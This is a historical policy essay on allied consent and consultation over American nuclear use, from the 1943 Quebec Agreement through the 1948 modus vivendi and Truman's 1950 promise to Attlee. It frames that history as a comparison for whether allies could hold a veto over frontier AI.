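# Allied vetoes over nuclear weapons, and whether allies could hold one over frontier AI

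## What it means for an ally to hold a veto

An allied veto over nuclear weapons is one state's right or practical ability to stop its ally from using them. The first dates from August 1943, when the United States and Britain agreed in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943, reproduced by Atomic Archive) that neither would use the atomic bomb against a third party without the other's consent. That promise lasted less than five years. American presidents have since given allied governments a say in many other ways: a promise that the president will speak to the prime minister first, a second key to a missile, the job of flying the bombs, or a seat on the committee that plans for their use. Most of these fall short of a veto, and governments have usually preferred not to specify by how much.

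Majnemer (2025), in *A Nuclear Veto?*, describes a trade-off between credibility and consensus. If many governments can block a nuclear strike, an enemy has less reason to fear one. If none can, weapons on an ally's soil may draw it into a war it did not want, since an enemy may strike back at the country the bombs came from whether or not that country agreed to their use. The problem did not end with the Cold War, because the United States still keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

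The general question is whether an ally's veto can restrain the government of a nation that holds a decisive technology, or a small group inside that government. For American nuclear weapons, the group is one person. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, on the website The President and the Bomb, defines the American doctrine: authority to use the weapons comes from the president alone, and the order needs nobody else's consent. An ally with a working veto would be an outside check on the president at a point where the American system has no formal check of its own.

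Artificial intelligence now raises the same question. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power (specialised chips, with the data centres and electricity to run them) can run as many copies of the system as the chips allow. The research organisation Forethought estimates in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. It also warns that the small number of people leading the few organisations that develop frontier AI could use exclusive access to it to seize power. A developer can copy weights to another building and keep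 the original, whereas a warhead is in only one place, and this difference matters for everything an ally might want to control.

### Consent, consultation, keys and custody

Officials have used the vocabulary of this subject loosely, sometimes on purpose, so this report defines its terms. The possessor is the state that owns and controls the weapon or AI system. The veto-holder is the ally whose agreement the possessor needs before it may act.

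Consent means that the possessor may not go ahead unless the ally agrees. Consultation only obliges the possessor to inform the ally and hear its view, and the possessor still decides. Under a 1971 arrangement between Britain and West Germany, for example, the British prime minister had to consult the German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but did not need the chancellor's agreement. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO would have decided on nuclear use, writes that consultation within the alliance often meant telling the other members about a decision already taken. There was hardly any consultation during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

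"Joint decision", the Anglo-American formula for using American bases in Britain in an emergency, falls between consent and consultation. The phrase sounds like consent, but the full wording makes the decision joint "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The National Security Archive (2005), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, calls that language an escape clause.

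Under a dual key, two governments must each take a physical step before anyone can use the weapon. Custody means physically possessing and guarding the warhead, which is separate from owning the missile or aircraft that carries it. An ally can own the aircraft, train the pilot and run the airfield while American soldiers have custody of the bomb.

A safe-deposit box works like a dual key. The customer has one key, the bank has another, and the box opens only when both turn. Each alone has negative control, the power to keep the box shut, but they have positive control, the power to open it, only together. The comparison is imperfect because the bank also owns the vault and can hire a locksmith to drill the box open, so the customer's key protects the box only as long as the bank chooses not to do that.

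A veto is negative control, the power to stop a weapon from being fired. Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition in Canada, explained it to the public in 1963 by describing a gun with an American finger on the trigger and a Canadian one on the safety catch. The United States has always kept positive control, the power to fire, over its own warheads. Majnemer points out that allied aircraft can deliver the American bombs now in Europe only after Washington has authorised their use and handed them over. One proposal to change this came from the strategist Klaus Knorr, who suggested in 1963 that five NATO members should decide by majority vote in wartime. Three states without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the two that had them and ordered a strike. Michaels considers the scheme scarcely credible, which seems right, because no possessor has much reason to let others fire its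 weapons against its will. A veto is a smaller concession, and allies have had some success in asking for one.

A formal right to veto is also different from the practical ability to block a launch. Italy obtained a written agreement in 1962 that both governments had to approve any use of American nuclear weapons stockpiled there, but, as Majnemer recounts, only one type of missile in Italy had a physical second key. For the other weapons, the Italians had to trust the Americans to keep their word. In the 1980s, American crews in Europe could technically fire ground-launched cruise missiles from inside their bases, but the plan was to drive them to firing areas first, which required help from the host country's authorities. A United States Senate committee concluded in 1985 that the hosts therefore had "an effective potential veto", whatever the agreements provided.

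### The act, the territory and the forces

An ally can refuse to allow three different things: an action by the possessor, wherever it takes place; the use of the ally's territory; and the use of the ally's own forces. People call each of these refusals a veto, which causes a lot of confusion.

The Quebec clause covered the use of the bomb itself, wherever the bomber took off. Almost every arrangement since has covered territory or forces. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), a set of procedures for advising President Truman on the use of atomic weapons, mentions foreign consent only for governments whose bases the United States could not use for atomic strikes without it. Similarly, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander, after a nuclear attack on the United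 States, to respect any agreements with allies when firing "from friendly foreign territory". By the National Security Archive's account, Washington would have had to ask Tokyo before bringing nuclear weapons onto Japanese soil in a wartime emergency, but otherwise had broad freedom to use them.

A made-up example shows how little an ally's veto can restrict a possessor. Suppose a possessor has 1,000 warheads and keeps 20 of them at an airbase in an allied country. The ally's pilots are assigned to deliver 10 of these, and the possessor's pilots the other 10. The possessor decides to strike a third country over a dispute that doesn't involve the ally, and the ally's prime minister objects. She grounds her pilots, but the possessor can still use 990 warheads, or all 1,000 if it flies in more of its own aircraft. She then closes the base and her airspace. The possessor complies fully, which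 leaves it 980 warheads, and it carries out the strike with one of them from a submarine in mid-ocean.

Both of her refusals worked, but she still had no veto over the strike. Only a promise that covered the submarine could have given her one, and no physical lock would have enforced that promise. Her refusals did keep her country's soil and pilots out of the attack, which is worth something, though it may not spare her country the retaliation.

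An ally that refuses the use of its territory comes closer to stopping the act when the possessor has nowhere else to go. The first American submarines with Polaris missiles had to operate in the North Sea because the missiles had a fairly short range, and the United States wanted a berth for them in Scotland. In 1960 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that the two countries decide jointly on any launch within 100 miles of British territory. President Eisenhower thought that impractical. In return for the berth, he agreed only that no missile would be launched from British territorial waters without British consent, and that elsewhere he would take "every possible step to consult".

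The same division applies to AI. A state can refuse the use of its data centres or forbid its agencies to work with a system, but neither refusal prevents the possessor from running the same weights at home.

### Four questions to put to any veto

This report asks the same four questions, listed below, about arrangements as different as a wartime promise and a missile key. The questions are a working tool made for this comparison and don't come from any treaty or earlier study.

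1. Does the ally learn of the act in time?
2. Can it stop the act, or make it costly?
3. Can the possessor cheaply cancel the arrangement?
4. Would the ally dare to refuse?

An ally cannot veto a decision it learns about too late, even if a written agreement gives it a veto. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told NATO in 1954 that in some contingencies there would be no time to consult, and Michaels finds that the allies accepted that a surprise attack on the United States would be such a case. The country that holds the weapons may also fail to tell its ally what it is doing, even when there is time. In July 1965 Canadian officials learned that the US Air Force had moved nuclear weapons for its interceptor aircraft to Goose Bay, a base in Canada, after earlier claims that Washington had no immediate plans to do so.

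The question about stopping the act covers hindering it as well as preventing it, because allies can rarely prevent it outright. An ally without a key may still be able to close its airspace, block a road or withdraw support that the operation needs. Majnemer lists such options for the countries that host American bombs, but doubts that any host would be willing or able to use them against a determined United States. Still, a refusal that doesn't prevent the act can make it slower and more expensive, and a possessor may decide that it isn't worth carrying out.

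The main weakness of a personal promise is that it is easy to cancel. In December 1950 Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the United States would consult Britain before using the bomb, unless the United States itself was attacked. In 1953 Britain asked the new Eisenhower administration to renew that assurance, and it declined. It could do so without breaking a promise, because the assurance was Truman's and he had left office. A veto held through a physical key is harder to cancel, since the possessor has to rebuild the lock or take the weapon away, and the ally will probably notice.

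An ally may not want a veto, or may not dare to use one, though people tend to assume otherwise. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government worried that if Denmark were known to have influence over nuclear decisions, the government would face heavy political pressure at home never to agree to nuclear use. West German officials wanted a say, but recognised that giving several countries a veto would make deterrence less believable. In 1983, British ministers rejected a dual key for American cruise missiles, partly because asking for one would suggest that Britain had lost confidence in the United States. An ally that finds it too awkward to ask for a veto in peacetime may find it even harder to use one in a crisis, when it depends on the possessor for its survival.

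A bad answer to any one of the four questions can make a veto ineffective. For example, even a perfect lock gives an ally no real veto if the ally will always turn its key when told to.

### The arrangements by date

The list follows the National Security Archive except where a line names another source. It is certainly incomplete, because several agreements with host countries remain classified.

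- August 1943: Britain and the United States promise each other not to use the bomb against third parties without consent.
- January 1948: a new understanding between Britain, Canada and the United States cancels that promise, as the National Security Council's study records.
- December 1950: Truman assures Attlee of consultation in private; in public he offers only to keep him informed.
- January 1952: Truman and Winston Churchill make the emergency use of American bases in Britain a matter for joint decision, and Canada receives similar terms.
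- December 1957: NATO agrees that the United States will store warheads in Europe for allies to use in wartime, under dual keys, according to Michaels.
- February 1958: Britain agrees to take American Thor missiles with a two-key system.
- June 1958: the Murphy–Dean report sets out how president and prime minister would reach a joint decision.
- 1960: Eisenhower promises that no Polaris missile will leave British waters without consent.
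- January 1962: Italy obtains its written right of consent, which Majnemer quotes.
- May 1962: in the Athens Guidelines, the United States and Britain undertake to consult NATO on nuclear use anywhere in the world, if time permits.
- 1963: Canada's agreement on American warheads requires both governments to authorise their use, as Majnemer reports.
- September 1965: Canada and the United States let the commander of their joint air defence use the warheads in an emergency without waiting for either government.
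- December 1966: NATO creates the Nuclear Planning Group, by Michaels's account for policy in peacetime and not for decisions in war.
- 1968: West Germany obtains a limited consultation agreement with Washington; NATO promises "special weight" to the views of host states, Majnemer adds.
- 1971: Britain undertakes to consult West Germany about British weapons there, as Michaels describes.
- May 1983: Britain and the United States update their understanding without a second key for cruise missiles, also according to Michaels.
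- February 1986: President Mitterrand pledges to consult West Germany before using French tactical weapons on its territory, Michaels reports.
- 2022: a NATO factsheet that Majnemer cites makes any nuclear mission depend on approval by the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation by the American president and British prime minister.

More host countries may follow. American officials have signalled that they are open to basing nuclear-capable aircraft in additional NATO states, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *US weighs expanding nuclear-sharing arrangements in Europe* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026), though the talks are confidential and may change nothing. Poland and Lithuania confirmed in June that they were discussing their role (ABC News, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*, 2026). The reviews were still going on at the end of July,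 and *NATO aims to expand nuclear deterrence in Europe amid Russian threats* (Towfigh Nia, 2026) reports that experts believe American bombs might already be back at Lakenheath, an air base in England.

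## The written promise of consent in the Quebec Agreement, 1943 to 1948

Britain was in a weak position when it obtained the consent clause in August 1943. Two years earlier, British scientists had been ahead of the Americans, and the British government had shown little interest when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project.

### What each side brought to the bargain

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an extremely efficient explosive. The Maud Committee, a group of senior scientists, took up the idea and reported in July 1941 on how to build a uranium bomb. By September Britain had become the first state to decide to acquire one, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Churchill approved the decision,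 though Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, quotes him as being personally "quite content with the existing explosives" but unwilling to stand in the way of improvement.

American research had less urgency at that point. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Roosevelt's chief science advisers, wondered whether it should continue. After they had studied the Maud report, Roosevelt proposed that the two countries work together, but the British thought they were ahead in the science and did not take up the offer. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had argued that whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could dictate terms to the rest of the world. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy".

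Within about a year Britain was close to that position. The American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that full-scale construction was out of the question in wartime, and he worried that the early British research was "a dwindling asset". American behaviour justified his worry. Officials in Washington were reluctant to let British scientists join the project, and Groves persuaded Roosevelt and his advisers to limit the exchange of information strictly. The standoff lasted until Churchill and Roosevelt met at Quebec.

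By then the United States had the money, the plants and most of the work in progress. Britain could offer its scientists and what remained of its head start. Given this imbalance, the consent clause was a remarkable gain for Britain. Ruane, in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*, describes it as the one vital respect in which the junior partner was an equal.

### Five articles and a committee

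Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement on 19 August 1943. It refers to the bomb project by its British code name, Tube Alloys. The two countries would pool what they had, on the stated grounds that duplicate plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste war resources.

In the first article, the United States and Britain promised never to use the bomb against each other. The second article, as Atomic Archive reproduces it, contains the veto: "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". In the third, they agreed not to share information about the project with anyone else unless both consented.

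In the fourth article, Britain conceded that the president would set the terms on which it shared any industrial or commercial benefit after the war, because the United States carried the burden of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered fair. The agreement therefore allowed Britain to forbid the use of an American bomb and the president to restrict a British nuclear industry.

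The fifth article created the Combined Policy Committee in Washington and set rules for exchanging information between the two countries. The rules were generous for scientific research. For the design and operation of large plants, where the Americans were furthest ahead, they allowed exchange only under ad hoc arrangements that the committee approved, a restriction Britain came to regret after the war.

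The consent article is one line long and sets no procedure for requesting consent, no deadline for an answer and no expiry date. The preamble mentions only safety "in the present War", so it was open to argument whether the promise still applied after the fighting ended. The article bound both countries, so Britain would also have needed American consent to use a bomb of its own. That restriction had no practical effect in 1943 because Britain had no bomb and no prospect of one.

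The committee had three American members (Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and Conant), two British members and one Canadian, the minister C. D. Howe. It agreed the programme of work, kept the project under review, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant, all subject to the governments' control. Its functions did not include approving the use of the bomb.

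Howe's seat gave Canada a part in running the project. But only Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement, and the promise in its second article was to "each other", so Canada had no right of consent, although American politicians later believed that it did.

### The consent of July 1945

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill first put in writing the idea of using the atomic bomb against Japan. They wrote in an aide-mémoire, a short initialled record of their conversation, that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", who should be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. The two leaders also agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides chose to end it.

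A promise made this way is easy to lose. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the aide-mémoire. After he died in April 1945, responsible American officials had no authenticated text, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photostat that a trusted officer had flown out to him.

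The Americans remembered the Quebec clause. On 30 April Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that Washington would soon need to know the British view on using the bomb. In Hymans's reconstruction, Anderson asked Churchill for comments on 2 May. Churchill replied briefly on 21 May, and Anderson drafted Wilson's orders the same day. Churchill returned them with minor revisions on 18 June. Wilson asked for final confirmation on 28 June, and Churchill initialled the note on 1 July (Ruane dates this to 2 July). By Hymans's dates the exchange took 62 days, and the papers were waiting for Churchill for 47 of them. Most of the discussion was about the proper form for British consent.

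The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record Britain's consent in a few lines under the third item. Wilson said that the British government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan, and added that the prime minister might want to discuss it with President Truman at their coming conference. The committee noted that the two governments had agreed. Howe attended, but the minute mentions no Canadian agreement.

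Britain attached no conditions to its consent. Hymans points out that it covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any other Japanese targets the Americans might have chosen. Britain also sent a scientist and a military officer to the Pacific island the bombers flew from, to show that it accepted a share of the responsibility. The two men followed the second bomb to Nagasaki in an observation plane.

### How much thought lay behind it

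Churchill claimed in his memoirs that there was never a moment's discussion about whether to use the bomb. Hymans calls this disingenuous, because Churchill had made sure that hardly anyone could discuss it. He repeatedly refused to fully brief the Cabinet, the ministers for the armed services or the Chiefs of Staff, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's requests. No Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in any nuclear decision until Clement Attlee became prime minister, according to *The Nuclear Certificate*, a British Academy publication. Attlee replaced Churchill halfway through the Potsdam Conference, the Allied summit of July 1945, and by his own account knew "absolutely nothing" about the weapon then.

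The few men who did know worried mostly that the Allies would use the bomb without any diplomatic preparation. In March 1944 Anderson warned Churchill that the world faced a choice between international control of atomic energy and an arms race with the Soviet Union. He asked Churchill to brief ministers and the Chiefs, and to consider inviting the Russians to help design a system of control. Churchill refused, and refused again in April.

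Anderson and his colleagues then arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make the case to Churchill in person. The meeting, in May 1944, went badly; Bohr recalled that Churchill "scolded us like two schoolboys". With British coaching, Bohr saw Roosevelt in August and came away thinking the president was sympathetic. About three weeks later, at Hyde Park, Churchill and Roosevelt rejected any international agreement on the bomb's "control and use".

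By 1945 the doubters could do little. Cherwell told Churchill in March that Britain could not intervene in the American debate at that point, and he trusted the Americans to make some proposal before they used the weapon. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative and raised the possibility of giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning.

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so easily. The official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought the British knew that their opinion counted for little in the Pacific war and hoped to earn atomic cooperation afterwards by causing no trouble. Ehrman took the silence of the British Chiefs of Staff as deference to the Americans. Hymans answers that the Chiefs had not been told enough to form an opinion. Later historians, including Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin, argued that Churchill wanted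 the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union after the war.

Hymans thinks that Churchill failed to see how important the bomb was. He wanted the atomic project to stay exclusively Anglo-American because he hoped for a permanent union of the two countries' interests. He took little interest in the weapon itself until 22 July, when he read the full report of the first test, almost three weeks after giving his consent. Hymans bases this partly on the slow paperwork, since a man who saw the bomb as a decisive weapon against Stalin would hardly have left the file for weeks. This evidence seems weaker than Hymans makes it. Germany surrendered on 8 May, in the middle of the correspondence, and a busy prime minister can neglect a paper because he decided the answer long ago. On any of these accounts, though, Churchill was the only man in London who could have refused, he did not want to, and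 nobody around him was in a position to make him reconsider.

### Whether Britain could have refused

Ruane argues that the Americans made the request more out of diplomatic courtesy than obligation. British atomic officials had learned through a back channel that the Quebec terms did not bind Roosevelt's successor, and by June the Americans had chosen the first target on their own.

The Americans also made their decision outside the committee on which Britain sat. R. Gordon Arneson, recording secretary to Stimson's advisory Interim Committee, told Johnson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that Stimson thought he and General George Marshall should put the question of using the bomb to the president. Arneson may have oversimplified, since Ruane cites a 1 June meeting of the Interim Committee for the choice of target. Neither account gives the British any part in the decision.

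*What's the context* (2015), on the British government's history blog, concludes that the British did not intend to oppose the decision and that Attlee wanted an early end to the war as much as Churchill had. Even Hymans, who thinks Britain might have influenced American thinking if it had started early in 1944, finds it hard to imagine an outright veto succeeding against a determined United States.

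Britain had no means of enforcing a refusal, even though one given on 4 July would have reached Truman in time, 33 days before Hiroshima. The bombs, the bombers and the airfield were all American. Britain could have threatened to leave the partnership, but it needed the partnership more than the Americans did.

Attaching conditions to consent would have been a more realistic use of the clause, but Churchill gave up that chance too. When Truman's officials asked for his consent in early July, he could have made it depend on the terms of Japan's surrender, or on the kind of warning that Halifax had suggested. Instead he gave it without asking for anything in return. Two weeks later, on 18 July, he urged Truman to soften the demand for unconditional surrender so that the Japanese could save some military honour. Truman replied that they had none left after Pearl Harbor, and the discussion ended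 there. Nobody can know whether Truman would have listened if Churchill had made his consent conditional.

### The attempt to replace the agreement

Attlee went to Washington in November 1945, with Anderson in his party, to settle how the partnership would work in peacetime. On 16 November Attlee, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Groves and Anderson signed a second paper, addressed to the chairman of the Combined Policy Committee, that set out the headings of a new agreement.

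When the committee took up that paper late in 1945, Robert Patterson, the new secretary of war, explained that the visit had been too short to prepare a formal document. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, he described the Groves–Anderson paper as a basis for discussion and said it would replace the Quebec Agreement, including the article on commercial uses.

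Brown writes that the November settlement was meant to keep a provision for prior consultation on the use of the weapons. If so, within about three months of Hiroshima the right of consent would have been reduced to a right to be consulted, with the agreement of Anderson, the main British negotiator of the original clause. Brown links this provision to the leaders' public declaration of November, whereas Patterson's remarks suggest that the Groves–Anderson paper was the intended replacement.

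Either way, the replacement never took effect. Brown writes that Bush, Groves and the secretary of state, James Byrnes, opposed the terms, and that Truman soon abandoned them. Arneson's internal State Department summary, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how the redrafting collapsed in 1946. American members of the committee asked whether Article 102 of the United Nations Charter would require them to register a new agreement with the UN, which could upset the negotiations there on international control. Meanwhile, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

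In April 1946 the British suggested avoiding the registration problem by having the committee record the terms of cooperation in its minutes. The Americans rejected this because even an entry in the minutes would change the basis laid down at Quebec and they would have to report it.

Attlee then argued the point with Truman in a long exchange of telegrams. He said Britain had given up its own atomic work for the joint project and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. He complained that the Americans were keen to cooperate over raw materials, where they benefited, but much less keen elsewhere. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" had meant basic science only, and that he would not have signed the memorandum on any other understanding.

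So the replacement failed, and the consent clause stayed in place by default. Almost nobody in Congress knew that it existed.

### Congress and the clause

Senator Brien McMahon's bill for the Atomic Energy Act at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Truman signed the act that August. Under it, passing on restricted data, whether civilian or military, could carry the death penalty.

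The act conflicted with the secret Quebec Agreement, whose terms Congress did not learn until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Brown writes that, from the American point of view, the act supplanted all the wartime agreements. That was true of the provisions on sharing information, but American officials evidently didn't think the act had ended the consent clause, since they spent the end of 1947 trying to get rid of it.

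The same act made disclosure unavoidable, because it created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and required it to keep a joint committee of Congress informed. It would be awkward to reveal that the United States had promised to obtain British consent before using the bomb, and that Britain was receiving half of the uranium from the Belgian Congo while American bomb production was short of uranium. Both facts looked worse in 1947 than they had during the war, because Truman was now taking a hard line with the Soviet Union and many Americans regarded the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of their security.

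In November 1947, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper met Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett and Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, who recorded the conversation in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*. The senators had known for some time about the agreement, which they thought required the consent of both Britain and Canada. Lovett explained that the consent clause came partly from British fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. He said the State Department wanted to scrap the clause and any other arrangement it found embarrassing, get most of the British uranium stockpile shipped to Canada, and have all three countries look hard for more ore.

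Vandenberg connected this to the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding western Europe, so Britain's veto over the bomb and its reconstruction money became part of the same negotiation. He asked whether he could tell people that the United States would receive strategic materials in return for the aid. At the end of the meeting he said he was satisfied with Lovett's aims, but would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to England if Lovett did not achieve them.

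### Uranium as a bargaining asset

Since June 1944 the two countries had bought uranium together through the Combined Development Trust, a body under the Combined Policy Committee. The Trust tried to gain control of every high-grade deposit outside the Soviet Union. At the late-1945 meeting Groves reported that he hoped to exhaust the Congo mines within ten years, and the committee reaffirmed the policy.

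In July 1946 the partners agreed, as a temporary measure, to divide newly available ore equally. Britain's programme was at an early stage and could use little uranium, so by late 1947 it had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons, while the American programme did not have enough. This gave Britain an advantage over the United States, which was stronger in almost every other way.

Lovett opened the talks at the committee's meeting of 10 December 1947 by speaking of common security and of resuming an old friendship, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). He also told the British and Canadians that Washington had brought the timetable forward to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on aid to Europe. It is unclear from the minutes whether any American repeated Vandenberg's threat to the British, but Lovett's remark about the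 timetable was a strong hint of it. When a British member, Sir Gordon Munro, asked what would become of the wartime agreements, Lovett said that the governments should try to get them out of the way, except for the parts that were still useful, such as joint purchasing.

British negotiators arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile, according to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (Lovett, 1948), which he prepared for the joint congressional committee. The Americans argued that no part of the Western world could feel secure if uranium shortages held back their bomb production. Midway through the talks the British team went home to consult and came back ready to give way. Lovett credited the Canadians with putting in "some good words" for the American side in London.

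### What Britain received in the modus vivendi

The Combined Policy Committee adopted the result on 7 January 1948 as a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement that holds until the parties make a permanent one. It superseded the Quebec Agreement and ended the duty to obtain consent.

The United States gained all of the Congo's production for two years and 250 tons of ore that had been on its way to Britain. Britain also agreed to transfer all but a small fraction of its idle stockpile to the Americans.

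In return Britain kept its place on the committee and enough uranium for its current projects. It also obtained an exchange of technical information in nine areas. One of these, according to a footnote to later US State Department minutes, was the design of natural-uranium reactors whose power would be put to use. The end of the Quebec Agreement also released Britain from the fourth article, under which the US president could limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy.

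The information Britain received was worth less than it looked. Lovett told Congress that the terms were "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the Americans stood to learn more than they gave. He had reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to persuade legislators who disliked sharing, but Arneson's later summary supports his main point. The exchange continued, but in practice the United States was more restrictive than Britain would have liked.

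The settlement was deliberately modest in form. Lovett's lawyers had advised him that a modus vivendi was an informal, interim arrangement that did not require the Senate's approval. It would last until a convention on international control of atomic energy, which never came. The settlement was recorded as a committee minute, a device the Americans had rejected when the British suggested it in April 1946, and it ended a promise that a president and a prime minister had signed. Nobody ever formally ended the minute, but when asked about it in Parliament 36 years later, the British prime minister replied that it had not been a formal agreement between governments and that later agreements or events had overtaken nearly all of it (Hansard, 1984).

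### What the clause was worth

The clause was used once, to approve a plan the Americans had already made, and Britain then gave it up as part of a deal over ore. This could suggest that the clause was worthless. Lovett describes a British Cabinet determined to keep its uranium but mentions no comparable struggle over the right to forbid an atomic attack. British records may show otherwise. But if Brown is right about November 1945, Britain had been willing to settle for consultation instead of consent two years earlier.

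Britain also had its own reason to want the clause removed. It had secretly begun developing an atomic bomb in January 1947, and under the Quebec terms it would have needed American consent to use one. British officials told the State Department about this work in March 1948, two months after the modus vivendi removed the restriction.

However, the effort the Americans put into dealing with the clause suggests that they thought it still mattered. Lovett listed it first among his aims in November 1947, and told Congress in January 1948 that ending the wartime agreements had been the State Department's chief concern. A senator was prepared to attach conditions to an ally's aid because of the clause and the uranium. Lovett himself said that the clause "appeared to bind this country", though he described the obligation as one to consult Britain, when the text required Britain's consent.

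The American effort to cancel the clause shows that it had some value in a negotiation, but not that a president would have obeyed it in a war. Cancelling it was worth something to officials in Washington because they did not want to break a written promise to Britain, or to explain to Congress why one existed. It is hard to say how much they gave up in return, because the clause, the ore and the information were all in one package. The ore probably mattered most. US State Department minutes of a later committee meeting show Lovett recalling that the United States had undertaken the talks because of its great need for raw materials.

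Secrecy had weakened the promise from the beginning. Roosevelt and Churchill could make it quickly because they asked nobody else, but as a result no one in Congress had a stake in keeping it. When legislators found out, they saw it as a foreign government's veto over an American weapon, and they had the power to withhold money that Britain badly needed.

Britain gave up the clause just before the danger Lovett had described grew. Later in 1948, during the Berlin airlift, the United States stationed aircraft in Britain that might one day carry atomic bombs, with no explicit terms for how it could use them from there. When Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950, alarmed that Truman might use the bomb in Korea, he no longer had a written promise to invoke.

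## Consultation and joint decision after 1948

Attlee's journey was a reaction to Truman's press conference of 30 November 1950. With Chinese troops pushing back the United Nations forces in Korea, Truman told reporters that "there has always been active consideration" of using the atomic bomb there. The White House then issued a clarification, which the National Security Council quoted in its 1952 study. Truman explained that possessing any weapon implied considering its use, that only the president could authorise the atomic bomb, and that he had not done so. This probably did little to reassure the British, who worried that Truman could decide alone.

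### The assurance of December 1950

In a position paper for the talks, Truman's advisers expected the British to insist that the United States not use the bomb without consulting them, and probably not without their agreement. They advised Truman to make no commitment that restricted American action, but to stress his reluctance to use the bomb and his wish to "move in step with the British".

At the fifth meeting, on 7 December, Truman promised more than that. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, by the American diplomat Philip Jessup (1950), records Truman's announcement that he and Attlee had just discussed the bomb in private. Truman said that the two governments had always been partners in the matter and that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's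 word was no good, it "wasn't made any better by writing it down". Attlee thanked him. The official American account of the meeting left out the exchange, and the State Department kept a single copy of Jessup's note.

Truman's advisers corrected him the next day. He left the sixth meeting to confer in his office with Acheson, the secretary of state, and several others, including Lovett, who had negotiated the end of the Quebec clause. Lovett reminded them how strongly Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had objected to that clause. Arneson drafted two sentences for the joint communiqué, Truman approved them, and Acheson got the British ambassador to accept them. In the published *Joint Statement Following Discussions With the Prime Minister of Great Britain* (American Presidency Project, 1950), Truman hopes that world conditions will never call for the bomb and expresses a "desire" to keep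 Attlee "at all times informed of developments" that might change the situation.

If Truman had decided a week later to bomb Chinese supply bases in Manchuria, he would have needed Attlee's agreement under the Quebec clause, and a refusal would have blocked the bombing, at least on paper. Under his spoken promise, he had to ask what Attlee thought but could then go ahead. The communiqué recorded only his wish to keep Attlee informed of changes in the situation.

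The Americans then tried to remove the stronger promise from the record. When officials compared minutes, they found that the British had recorded Truman's words of 7 December. The Americans argued that the president had corrected himself and that this changed the record of the conference. By Jessup's account, the British refused to alter the copy in their own files but deleted the passage from the copy they exchanged with Washington. Arneson later told the British Embassy that the American position was the paragraph in the communiqué, "no more and no less".

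The British thought Truman's word would hold as long as he was president, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1952 Churchill, who was prime minister again, heard a rumour that the United States might use nuclear weapons against dams on the Yalu River. He wrote urgently to Truman that this "would be out of all proportion to Korean events". Washington had no such plan, and Truman answered within two days. The personal channel clearly worked, but Churchill had started the exchange himself because of a rumour.

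Canada received the weaker version of the promise. Soon after the summit, American diplomats told the Canadians that the same loose understanding applied to them. A. D. P. Heeney, a senior Canadian official, reported to his prime minister that the Atomic Energy Act prevented Washington from committing itself to consult any government. The president would only keep Canada informed. American nuclear weapons had begun arriving at Goose Bay the previous summer.

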